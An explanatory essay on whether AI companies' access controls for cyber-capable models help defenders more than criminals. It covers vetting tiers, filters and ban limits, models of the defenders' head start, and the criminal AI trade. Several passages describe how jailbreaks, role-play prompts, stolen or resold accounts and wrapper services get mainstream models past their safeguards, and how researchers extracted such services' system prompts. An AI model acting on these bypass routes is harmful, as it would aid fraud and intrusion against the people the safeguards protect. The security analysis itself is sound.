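# Do AI providers' access controls give defenders a lasting edge over criminals?

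## What can an AI provider control, and how are users checked?

Access controls are the measures an AI company uses to decide who may use its models and for what, including identity checks, permission tiers, filters, monitoring and bans. They matter a great deal in computer security because a model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank's engineers repair it or help a thief break in. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, began giving vetted security workers stronger or less restricted models than everyone else could get, on the theory that defenders who receive a capability first can fix flaws before criminals find them.

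Defenders here are the people who protect computer systems. They include corporate security teams, independent researchers who look for flaws and report them, volunteers who maintain widely used free software, and staff at power companies and government agencies. Criminals attack systems or other people for money. They range from organised ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them, to petty fraudsters with little technical skill. State hackers are useful mainly as a comparison, since they have larger budgets and more patience than most criminals.

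How much a provider can control depends on where its model runs. A closed model runs only on servers that its provider controls or licenses. Users send requests to it over the internet, so the provider can refuse a request or cut off a customer. People usually log in to an account to use the model. Software connects through an application programming interface (API) using an API key, a secret string that charges the use to an account and works for anyone who has it.

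Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model, because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers that training produced. The developer may have trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but a person with some skill can train the refusals away. The developer also cannot watch what people do with their copies or take the copies back. When OpenAI set up its vetting programme, it predicted in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that many models with hacking skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and gave this as a reason to get its own models into defenders' hands first.

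### From sign-up to ban

The provider of a closed model starts checking users at sign-up, when it typically collects an email address or phone number, an IP address and, for paid use, payment details. With these it can block users from certain countries and notice when one card pays for many accounts. It still learns little about the person, so a customer with a stolen card looks much like any other at this stage.

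For riskier uses, the provider may add a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a practice taken from banking in which a company verifies a customer's identity before granting a service. OpenAI runs these checks for its cybersecurity programme through an outside firm, Persona. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals go through a government ID check and KYC checks, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the device. For companies, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes an equivalent "know your business" check, after which OpenAI decides for itself whether the company is eligible. These checks tie an account to a real person or firm, but they cannot establish what that person intends or who will be using the account a month later.

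The provider then places customers in permission tiers, which determine which models they can use and how readily those models refuse requests. Customers in the higher tiers promise to work only on systems they own or have permission to test. That promise is hard to check, because a request may include the target's name but seldom includes proof of the owner's consent. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) makes wider access depend on better evidence of who the user is, which systems they are testing and whether they are authorized to test them.

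The request then reaches the model, which its developer has trained to decline harmful tasks. The model has little information beyond the conversation. A request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", an example OpenAI gives, could come from a programmer repairing a product or a thief looking for a way in. Users can also try a jailbreak, a prompt or technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one test request in twelve, and a determined user can keep trying.

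Providers can also run filters, separate programs usually called classifiers, that score requests and answers for signs of misuse and can block an exchange even where the model would have complied. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that work on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Filters do badly when the evidence lies outside the text they score. A harmful project may consist of steps that each look innocent, and for Astra OpenAI worked on carrying context from one conversation to the next. Filters also block honest work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders met high refusal rates across the leading models, and OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might interrupt even tasks with no obvious connection to security.

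Monitoring is slower than checking individual requests, but it can find patterns in the provider's records that no single request would show. The provider can then act without closing the account. For example, OpenAI gives accounts it considers higher-risk a stricter version of Astra, which refuses a broader range of requests. But the provider can only see what happens on its own servers. Once a user has copied out a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), the provider cannot see whether the user runs it on a test machine or on a hospital's network. It also cannot review records that it has agreed not to keep.

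The last control is a ban, which closes the account and cancels its keys. The user keeps any answers they already have, and the ban does not stop them from returning under another name.

Providers learn about the customer through sign-up and KYC checks, while refusals and filters depend on the text of the request. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic built programmes that combine the two, so that what the company knows about a customer changes what the model will answer.

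### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work. Users could verify themselves for riskier security tasks, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme. In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, the first of four cyber-specific models that year by the count in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026). OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Cisco, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike among the early participants. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to government testers in the United States and Britain, and set aside $10 million in API credits for defensive work, with the first grants going to smaller security firms.

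A demonstration that OpenAI published in May shows how the tiers differ. The first request was for a working exploit of a publicly known flaw in React Server Components, a common web technology, supposedly to confirm that a repair had worked. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered a harmless version scanner instead. The same model wrote the exploit when used from a vetted account. The next request was to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 declined this even from the vetted account, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, then in preview with a small group, built the attack tool and tried it on a local test server. The printed request named a website but included no evidence that its owner had agreed, so at that tier OpenAI was relying on what it knew about the customer.

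GPT-5.5-Cyber was also hardly more skilled than GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had trained the model mainly to be more permissive. Vetted users mostly gained a model that refused fewer requests, and an outsider who could jailbreak the public version would have had much of the same ability.

In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme under the name Daybreak, with two tiers. Daybreak Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday defensive work. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to do better at certain tasks, such as finding unreported flaws. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives completion rates for advanced requests, including requests for chained exploits and ways around log-in checks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.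 Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, so nearly all of the blocking must have come from the model's own training. The test is OpenAI's own, and it concentrates on work that the company never intended Blue to support.

OpenAI required more of users as it made its models more permissive. A verified account is worth stealing, and a password is easy to steal with a fake log-in page. From 1 June, individuals who used the most permissive models had to turn on stronger account security, while organisations could instead attest that their single sign-on system (one company log-in for many services) resisted such theft. From 1 September, OpenAI required hardware security keys for every individual account in Daybreak. The passkey that Biometric Update describes is a cryptographic credential stored on a physical device, so a thief who has only the password cannot log in.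 A verified user can still lend out the account. The passkey also doesn't protect the API key, which may explain why API requests to GPT-6 Cyber, the newest model, must by default come from networks that OpenAI has approved.

In September, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", the top cybersecurity level in its own scheme for grading dangerous abilities. The rating means roughly that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human help. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company still released Astra broadly and relied on refusals, filters and monitoring to keep users from accessing its most dangerous skills. OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would also prevent some legitimate repair work, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

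GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November, at first only for selected Red customers. OpenAI reported that it beat Astra on most security tasks. Riley notes that Irregular, an AI security lab that also tested the models, found them broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. If Irregular is right, much of what OpenAI reserves for its most trusted customers is again permission to use abilities that a product on general sale already has but that its safeguards restrict.

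By the end of November, OpenAI's rules for the programme came to this:

| Access | Open to | Models that refuse less |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anyone with an account | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older general models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Those, plus GPT-6 Astra, the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models, and GPT-5.6-Cyber |
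| Daybreak Red with separate approval | Selected organisations | Those, plus GPT-6 Cyber |

In August, OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals. Now an individual researcher can apply only for Blue, and the newest models generally refuse a user with Blue alone as much as they refuse an unapproved user. Riley reports, though, that OpenAI was extending early Astra access to some individual researchers. Still, top-level access has become considerably more restricted than it was under the broad programme of February.

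Many of OpenAI's rules cover use that it would have trouble observing. Customers may not resell Daybreak access, pass other people's requests through it or build it into products for outsiders. Approved customers do not automatically get zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store their requests. They must ask for it separately, and OpenAI generally requires an additional safety set-up, called Private Safety Processing, before a project without retention can use GPT-6 Cyber. Security firms such as Accenture, IBM and PwC may use the models on behalf of clients under a partner scheme. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the partner keeps the access and the client gets the results. OpenAI has vetted the partner but depends on it to know the client.

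### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

*Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in early April 2026 so that they could search their own code for flaws. Anthropic expanded the group in June, after they had found thousands. A company that picks 50 known organisations has little need for automated checks on strangers. It also has less reason to worry about jailbreaks, since outsiders can't access the model. However, this also excludes all the defenders Anthropic did not pick.

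A separate Cyber Verification Program served other vetted security professionals. For everyone else, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its general models blocked most cybersecurity work, and the company was still trying to reduce how many ordinary programming requests they blocked by mistake.

On 6 October Anthropic merged the two programmes into one with three tiers, all of which include Claude Mythos 5.1. *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (정, 2026) describes how the tiers differ. Defense access is for companies, public bodies and universities that run security centres or analyse flaws. Red Team access also permits simulated attacks, except work that could cause large-scale damage. Specialized access is for a few institutions that test the protections of power grids, air traffic, telecoms, interbank transfers and government networks.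 Glasswing members moved into Specialized access automatically, and Anthropic vets new applicants together with the US government.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's designs have become more alike. Anthropic now takes applications from security teams in general, and OpenAI hand-picks the customers for its most permissive model. Google also gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted defenders first, in September.

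Anthropic has also begun to help defenders without giving each of them access to the model. Anthropic (2026) announced on 8 October that it would regularly scan open-source projects for free if their maintainers asked, and that it would send engineers as well as models to operators of critical infrastructure. A maintainer who receives a list of flaws has no privileged account for a criminal to steal, though the list needs protecting until the flaws are fixed.

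On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes an essay in which Amodei explained that Anthropic had judged its existing filters too weak for more capable models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reports the pause. The same essay described a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, explains that the training delay is to improve alignment and the security of the model's parameters, and that Anthropic's current models remain available. No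 particular incident prompted the training delay, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The release pause has no fixed end date and will last until the filters are good enough. Anthropic's October terms promise vetted customers its new models as they arrive. If Anthropic keeps to those terms during the pause, the only people with access to each new model until the pause ends will be defenders in the programme and anyone who gets in through a defender's account.

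## Why would access controls favour defenders, and what would make the edge last?

Vetting customers costs money, slows down honest researchers and shuts some of them out. The reason to do it anyway is to give defenders more or earlier access to powerful AI than attackers get, a strategy called differential access. Ee and colleagues at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argued for this strategy in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), eight months before OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber.

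Ee and colleagues argue that a developer whose model is good at hacking should keep it from attackers for as long as it can and meanwhile give it to defenders. Releasing the model to everyone would also give it to criminals. If the developer instead withholds it from everyone, attackers can still use open-weight models just behind the best closed ones or steal a closed model, and some states can build their own. Defenders then face attackers with better tools than theirs, which Ee and colleagues call an "offensive overhang".

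If attackers and defenders got the same AI model at the same time, attackers would have an advantage because they have less to do. An attacker must find a flaw, write an exploit and use it, while a defender must find the same flaw, write and test a fix, release it and wait for users to install it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) represents this contest as a game played in weekly rounds. Each side attempts one step per round, and a better AI model raises its chance of success. Once the attacker has a working exploit, it can do damage every week, though the damage shrinks as users install the fix.

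In the game by Landolt and colleagues, when both sides had the same model, moving from GPT-4o to the far stronger Claude Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changed the defender's losses. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker still had the previous model, the losses fell by more than a quarter and the frequency of attacks dropped to 0.26. These numbers are rough, because they had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the chances of success from benchmark results. They also assume that the attacker never gets the new model before the window ends, so their game shows why a gap would help defenders but not whether a provider can keep it open.

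### How much to restrict, and for whom

Ee and colleagues propose restricting a model more tightly the better it is at hacking. They suggest grading its skill on the British government's AI Security Institute scale, which runs from no skill to that of a well-resourced state, and then choosing among three approaches.

Promote Access is for modest abilities, roughly those that open-weight models already have. The developer opens the model to everyone, may even publish its parameters, and focuses on getting defenders to use it, for example through early access or subsidies. The drawback is that nobody monitors how criminals use it.

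Manage Access is for riskier models. The developer sorts users into tiers, much as OpenAI does with Daybreak. In the sample scheme, large security vendors and makers of operating systems get a model with minimal safeguards. Smaller vendors and independent researchers can have the model write an exploit that proves a flaw is real, but can't have it plan an attack on a particular target. Everyone else gets the ordinary safeguards. Managing access this way takes a lot of administration, which can slow the defenders it is meant to help.

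Deny by Default is for the most dangerous models, such as one that would give a poorly equipped gang the abilities of a state. Only a few defenders get access, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments do. Access to Anthropic's Project Glasswing was nearly this restricted at first. Other defenders can still benefit if the model's owner runs simulated attacks on their systems and tells them what it finds. But Ee and colleagues warn that such tight limits can themselves produce an offensive overhang. They also worry about water utilities, schools and hospitals, which are already popular targets for criminals and are unlikely to be among the few given access.

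All three approaches put defenders first because, if attackers will eventually get similar tools, restricting access only delays them, and the delay does little good unless somebody uses it to repair systems. This is also why Ee and colleagues choose defenders partly by how many other people they protect. Microsoft's software runs on more than 1.4 billion devices, so one repair there can do more good than thousands of repairs by individual firms. Ee and colleagues give equal priority to vital but weak organisations, such as many power companies, which need help to use the tools at all.

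The report acknowledges gaps in its plan. The chosen defenders become attractive targets, and the report leaves to later research the question of whether criminals would respond by hacking them.

### Three meanings of "edge"

People who promise defenders an edge can mean three different things. A one-time head start means that defenders have a capability until criminals get something comparable. A renewed lead is a series of head starts, one with each new model, so that criminals are always working with older tools. Lasting denial would mean that criminals never get the capability.

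Hardly anyone claims that access controls will keep powerful AI from criminals permanently. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) treats it as almost certain that AI with advanced hacking skills will become available worldwide. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. By August, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman was writing in *The Defender's Window* that open-weight models were only a few months behind in cyber capabilities. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) comes closest to arguing for denying access. It likens vetting AI users to banks' know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and aims to let fewer dangerous people reach a powerful model. That aim is modest, but achieving it would be useful even if some of them got through.

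The providers claim that defenders get a head start, which they can turn into a longer-lasting advantage. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) referred to "a durable advantage", and by June the company hoped for a permanent one. OpenAI wants to turn a temporary lead into a lasting defensive advantage.

Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give the fullest answer in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They compare AI models to fuzzers, which feed a program random input until it crashes. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people feared they would help attackers find flaws, and they did. But programmers now run them routinely as an important part of defence. The researchers expect the same of AI, because defenders will be able to remove flaws before new software ships. They add that attackers could have the advantage in the short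 term if AI companies release models carelessly.

On this account, the lasting part of defenders' advantage comes from better software, and it would remain even if every criminal had the same model. Access controls are meant to protect defenders during the dangerous years before the software improves. However, fuzzers ended up helping defenders without anyone checking who was using them, so that precedent supports optimism about AI in security more than it supports vetting.

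The providers' plans, including Anthropic's promise of new models to vetted customers, rely on renewing defenders' lead with each new model, which is a stronger promise than a single head start. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* urges companies to search for flaws continuously with the newest models while attackers are limited to open-weight ones. For that to work, the access controls must hold for every new model. Defenders must also fix the flaws one model finds before criminals get an equally capable one, because a newer model does not by itself repair flaws that defenders already know about.

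### The head start as a race

A simple model makes the claim easier to test. Call the head start H. It ends when criminals get usable access to the restricted capability through leaks, such as stolen accounts, resale and jailbreaks, or when an open-weight model catches up, whichever happens sooner:

H = the shorter of (time until usable leaks, time until a comparable open-weight model)

Defenders gain on a flaw only if they fix it and users install the fix within H.

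In an invented example, defenders use a new model to find 1,000 flaws on the first day, then fix half of the remaining flaws every two months. When an open-weight model catches up after six months, 125 flaws are still open. If criminals get access to the first model through leaks after four months, they find 250 open. If defenders instead need six months to fix half, 500 are still open when the open-weight model catches up.

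| Time to fix half | Open after 4 months | Open after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 250 | 125 |
| 6 months | about 630 | 500 |

Slow repair does more harm here than the leak. Only the ratio of the head start to the repair time matters in this model, so repairing twice as fast has the same effect as keeping criminals out for twice as long.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, reaches a similar result with random timing. Commey adds another deadline, the date on which the developer releases the model to the public. The chance that a defender finishes before both that date and the attackers' getting a substitute is:

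μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish their work, λ is the rate at which attackers get a substitute, and τ is the time until public release. The first part of the formula is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers get a substitute if there were no public release. The second is the chance that at least one of these events happens before the release. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a year of exclusive access gives defenders an 11% chance of finishing first, and extending it without limit adds almost nothing. The length of exclusive access that a company announces is therefore poor evidence of a head start.

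In Commey's model, more leak routes also shorten defenders' head start. If two independent routes each take a year on average to open, criminals gain access after six months on average. With four such routes, the average falls to three months. A provider can therefore do well against each route individually and still lose most of the head start.

The invented example favours defenders in several ways. It assumes a fixed stock of flaws, whereas programmers keep writing new ones. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a pool of flaws that refills and a limited capacity for repairs, and concludes that finding flaws faster is not enough alone. Suppose that 100 new flaws appear each month in the example and defenders find them at once. Even with the faster rate of repair, the backlog levels off at about 290. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds that discovery and repair are separate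 bottlenecks, so defenders who speed up only repair can still fall behind attackers who find flaws faster. Defenders can use a head start to clear old flaws, but a lasting edge depends on software shipping with fewer new ones.

The example also assumes that criminals look for the same flaws that defenders have fixed. If software contains far more flaws than anyone can find, the two sides will mostly find different ones, and a head start will help defenders little. If each further flaw is harder to find than the last, defenders who search first can fix most of the flaws that a given model can find. The essay *Cybersecurity after Mythos* takes this second, more hopeful view because Mythos Preview found several hundred flaws in Firefox but, by the essay's count, only one old flaw in some of the world's most heavily tested software. That count is too low, since Carlini and colleagues mention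 several dozen further findings from their search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A better test would be to run a new model on software that defenders had already fixed using the old one.

Finally, a fix can itself help attackers. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program, and the change often points to the flaw. According to Landolt and colleagues, turning a fix into an exploit once took days or weeks and now takes hours. Defenders' edge therefore depends partly on the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users. OpenAI found this gap in its own systems when follow-up checks showed that some fixes engineers had approved had not reached every machine.

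### When leaks are partial

A leak can be partial, although we have so far treated it as all or nothing. For example, a criminal may get a stolen account that works for one afternoon. Its value depends on how much the criminal can do with it, what it costs and how likely it is to lead to an arrest.

The amount of access matters because finding flaws depends partly on luck. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for just under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. If one run in a thousand succeeds, a thief whose account lasts for ten runs has about a 1% chance of finding such a flaw. In the invented example, a leak after four months comes when 250 flaws are open. If criminals get enough access to search a tenth of the software, they will find about 25 of them.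 Two months later the open-weight model arrives, and they can search for the 125 flaws still open on their own hardware for as long as they like.

Limits on how much someone can use a model help less when the result is easy to copy. One lucky run can produce an exploit for a program that millions of people use, and a criminal can then reuse or sell it without using the model again.

The price of access deters some criminals more than others. A petty fraudster can't afford to keep replacing banned accounts the way a ransomware gang expecting millions can. Resold access hardly matters if it costs more than the crime brings in. Detection can also deter criminals, since a cautious one may use a weaker model at home to avoid the provider's monitoring. Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that monitoring can be impractical when there are many users and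 requests, and that users can move to less scrupulous providers.

So H depends on the attacker and the task. Commey separates sophisticated attackers, who will look for a substitute, from opportunists, who use whatever is easy to get. Controls may keep holding back opportunists long after organised gangs have gained access. Lohn notes that a better model gives no benefit for tasks where a worse one is good enough, and OpenAI itself says that criminals can do real harm with mid-range models. For writing a convincing scam email, the head start ended some time ago.

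The most serious objection concerns defenders who are left out. A small hospital or a volunteer programmer without access to the restricted model has to look for a substitute, just as gangs do. If gangs find one sooner, restriction has given them an advantage over that hospital. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate open-weight release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, giving selected defenders a head start before public release in 31.3%, and keeping the model restricted indefinitely in 18.3%. These are shares of assumed cases and don't measure how probable each case is. But they show that reasoning alone can't settle the argument for access controls, because the answer changes with leak rates and repair rates, which have to be measured.

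### What would count as evidence

If access controls work as their advocates hope, working access to restricted models should be scarce, expensive and short-lived on criminal markets. Defenders should also have installed most of their fixes before a comparable open-weight model appears, and attacks on the systems they repaired shouldn't rise sharply after that.

The claim would be weaker if access were resold cheaply, reliably and in large volumes, or if many break-ins used flaws that defenders had found but not repaired in time. It would also be weaker if criminals did well with ordinary models, or without exploiting unknown flaws at all. A head start in finding unknown flaws doesn't stop a thief who already has the password, and *Cybersecurity after Mythos* argues that most security risks have nothing to do with such flaws.

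Much of the evidence comes from security firms, which sell more when their customers are frightened. TrendAI, for instance, uses Brockman's idea of a defender's window to promote products built on OpenAI's cyber models. Such firms often know the criminal markets better than anyone, but their findings are most convincing when they publish what they tested and how. AI companies also have a stake, since they sell the access and want their controls to look effective.

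An advertisement for an unrestricted model does not prove that the seller has one, because criminal sellers lie. The seller may be offering an old model under a new name, or may take the money and deliver nothing. A researcher learns much more by using the product than by reading the advertisement, but even a product that works may have few buyers.

Providers can report only on their own users. OpenAI concedes that "No single lab will have the full picture", and criminals already spread their work over several models and accounts. A provider that bans twice as many accounts as last year may be facing more abuse or getting better at spotting it. Its figures leave out the abusers it missed and those who moved to a model on their own computer.

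No one has a count of crimes prevented, either, because break-ins that never happened leave no record and we can't observe what would have happened without access controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI's effect on the frequency of attacks as unknown, and notes that recorded increases could come from better detection. So if few attacks are reported in the months after a restricted model appears, the controls may have held, criminals may have had no use for the model, or victims may not have noticed yet.

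## What is really being sold as criminal AI?

Since 2023, sellers on criminal forums, on Telegram and increasingly on the open web have offered chatbots that they say will write malware, scam emails and anything else ChatGPT refuses. Many claim to have built their own model. Researchers who bought or analyzed these products usually found that they ran on somebody else's model, most often one that an ordinary AI company sells to the public.

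ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026) sorts most of the criminal AI trade into three kinds of business. Some sellers run wrappers, which pass users' requests to a mainstream model with a jailbreak added. Others resell access to a mainstream model at a higher price. The rest take buyers' money and disappear. ThreatDown calls models trained from scratch for crime "vanishingly rare".

### WormGPT and the first study of the market

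The trade in criminal AI began with jailbreaks. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users found they could bypass its rules by asking it to play an AI without any. According to Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*, hackers packaged these jailbreaks as wrappers, and when OpenAI improved its safeguards, some criminals turned to GPT-J, a free open-weight model.

WormGPT, which went on sale in June 2023, ran on GPT-J. Its creator claimed to have trained it further on malware and on templates for phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. A subscription cost roughly €60 to €100 a month, and a private installation about €5,000. On 8 August the journalist Brian Krebs published the creator's identity, and WormGPT closed the same day.

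*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of the market that WormGPT opened. It searched nine underground marketplaces and forums for 145 keywords and collected 13,353 listings from the period between November 2022 and October 2023. Filtering with GPT-4 and checking by hand left 25 listings for 14 services. The study also found 198 similar chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, public websites where anyone can build a chatbot on top of an existing model.

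The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, two as free samples and seven by paying. Three other sellers, including WormGPT's, took their cryptocurrency and delivered nothing. Another grew suspicious when the researchers asked how well the product worked, and refused to sell.

To find out which model a product used, Lin and colleagues read its source code where they had it and otherwise watched its network traffic. For three unclear cases, they trained a classifier to recognise models by their answers. In tests, 87% of its identifications were correct. Of the seven services whose model they identified, six used OpenAI models. Three of those ran on GPT-3.5, and three ran on older Davinci models that answered harmful requests without a jailbreak. The seventh, FreedomGPT, used an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2. Of the 198 public chatbots, 174 ran on GPT-3.5.

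Prices ranged from 78 cents for 50 messages to $199 a month, and a higher price did not reliably mean better quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and performed worse than Evil-GPT, which cost $10. Even the most expensive service was cheap compared with conventional malware, since one ready-made computer worm sold for $399.

Much of what buyers got was bad. The two best services produced malicious code that compiled about two times in three, and the worst did so one time in twenty. Lin and colleagues then tested exploits that the services had written for two known flaws in VICIdial, a call-centre system. Of 50 exploits, 22 compiled and none worked. Eight of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw, and another eight fetched a web page about it. Some of the services' exploits did work on WebGoat, a practice system deliberately built with security flaws, so the models could produce the general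 form of an attack but couldn't fit it to a real target.

The services' phishing emails were no harder to recognise than older ones. Lin and colleagues showed 83 people a mix of emails, and participants recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails that predated GPT-3.5. The comparison is more informative than either figure alone, because participants also suspected more than a third of the genuine emails and saw no sender addresses.

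By March 2024, only four of the nine services still worked. Three had stopped when OpenAI retired the Davinci models in January, and two had lost their websites. Yet 24 of the 25 advertisements were still up, so judging the market by its advertisements would have overstated how many services still worked.

Even WormGPT, the best-known product, made little money. Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments totaling $28,325 to its cryptocurrency addresses. The last payments came in September 2023, about five weeks after it reportedly closed, so some customers may have paid for nothing, as the researchers did.

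### A brand without a model

After the closure, other sellers took over the name. In *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, Simonovich (2025) examined two of their products for the security firm Cato Networks. Different sellers had advertised them on BreachForums, a criminal forum, one in October 2024 and the other in February 2025. Both products wrote phishing emails and password-stealing scripts on request.

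Simonovich used jailbreaks to make the two chatbots reveal their system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator adds to every conversation. The February product answered that it ran on Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and its instructions were to bypass Grok's safeguards. The October product's instructions mentioned Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, and its answers included technical details that match Mixtral's design. This is good evidence but not proof, because chatbots are often wrong about which model they are and an operator can put false information into a system prompt.

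If Simonovich is right, one of the two sellers was easier to cut off than the other. In The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, he said xAI could in theory look for telltale system prompts and revoke the API keys used to send them, though he expected xAI and the sellers to keep adapting to each other. A seller who runs Mixtral on rented or private hardware has no key for Mistral to revoke. Neither company answered The Record's questions.

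The developer of Xanthorox, another product, made a bolder claim, advertising custom-built models on private servers, with no dependence on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, for $300 a month. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested it for the security firm Trend Micro and reported in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* that a large part of its system prompt was a jailbreak. A developer who had trained an unrestricted model would hardly need one. When they asked Xanthorox what model it was, it repeatedly answered that it was Google's Gemini Pro. They sent their findings to Google, which confirmed that Xanthorox had been using its models. Google's confirmation is much stronger evidence than the chatbot's answer, because Google can check its own records.

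Xanthorox was far better at programming than the products of 2023. When Sancho and his co-authors asked it for a tool that runs hidden code and another that disguises scripts, it produced clear, effective programs with instructions. But it couldn't search the internet and had no information about reasonably recent software flaws. The researchers suspect that its developer left out web access because Google might have noticed what customers were doing with it. Because the developer depends on Google, he or she also has to police customers a little, and threatened to close the account of anyone who used Xanthorox to make phishing sites.

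Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, saw similar progress in late 2025. WormGPT 4, another product using the old name, wrote a working script that encrypts a victim's PDF files for ransom. KawaiiGPT, which is free, wrote scripts for moving through a network and stealing emails. The scripts are useful to a beginner, but Unit 42 describes several as rudimentary. It did not test whether either product could find an unknown flaw.

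Unit 42's description of WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT as purpose-built models is doubtful. WormGPT 4's sellers would not tell Unit 42 whether they had trained a model or jailbroken an existing one. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* reports that KawaiiGPT passes requests to commercial models such as DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi.

The evidence about what customers were buying therefore varies a great deal from product to product:

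| Product | Price | Model underneath | Basis for the identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | €60 to €100 a month | GPT-J | Reports and the creator's own account |
| Evil-GPT (2023) | $10 | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | Source code |
| Xanthorox (2025) | $300 a month | Gemini, among others | Google's confirmation |
| WormGPT 4 (2025) | $50 a month or $220 for life | Unknown | None |

In a survey of the wider market, which Trend Micro published in January 2026, Ciancaglini and Sancho found no models that criminals had built themselves and were running on their own infrastructure. They attributed this to cost, because training a competitive model takes enormous amounts of computing power, data and expertise, while jailbreaking one that Google or OpenAI has already paid for is cheap. They also thought the market was settling around a few established sellers.

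Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a survey by another security firm, also reports borrowed models but describes a much less stable trade. Prices swing with takedowns and frauds, and many of the smaller names are "scam-of-the-month" services that relaunch under a new label when the old one fails. The two surveys could both be right if a few sellers last while many others come and go. Rapid7 says some sellers charge thousands of dollars for professional systems, which may run on the seller's own hardware. It gives no test results for these systems, so it is hard to tell whether the higher price buys a better model or only better service.

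### Who gets cheated, and who doesn't bother

Many victims of criminal AI are would-be criminals. Chester Wisniewski of the security firm Sophos told Scientific American that scammers often prey on inexperienced hackers, many of them teenagers. A buyer who pays for a hacking tool and receives nothing can't easily go to the police. Ciancaglini and Sancho found one site that used the WormGPT name to seek investors for a "next-generation" model. Its operators claimed to have raised more than $3 million from 147 people, a figure the researchers treat with suspicion.

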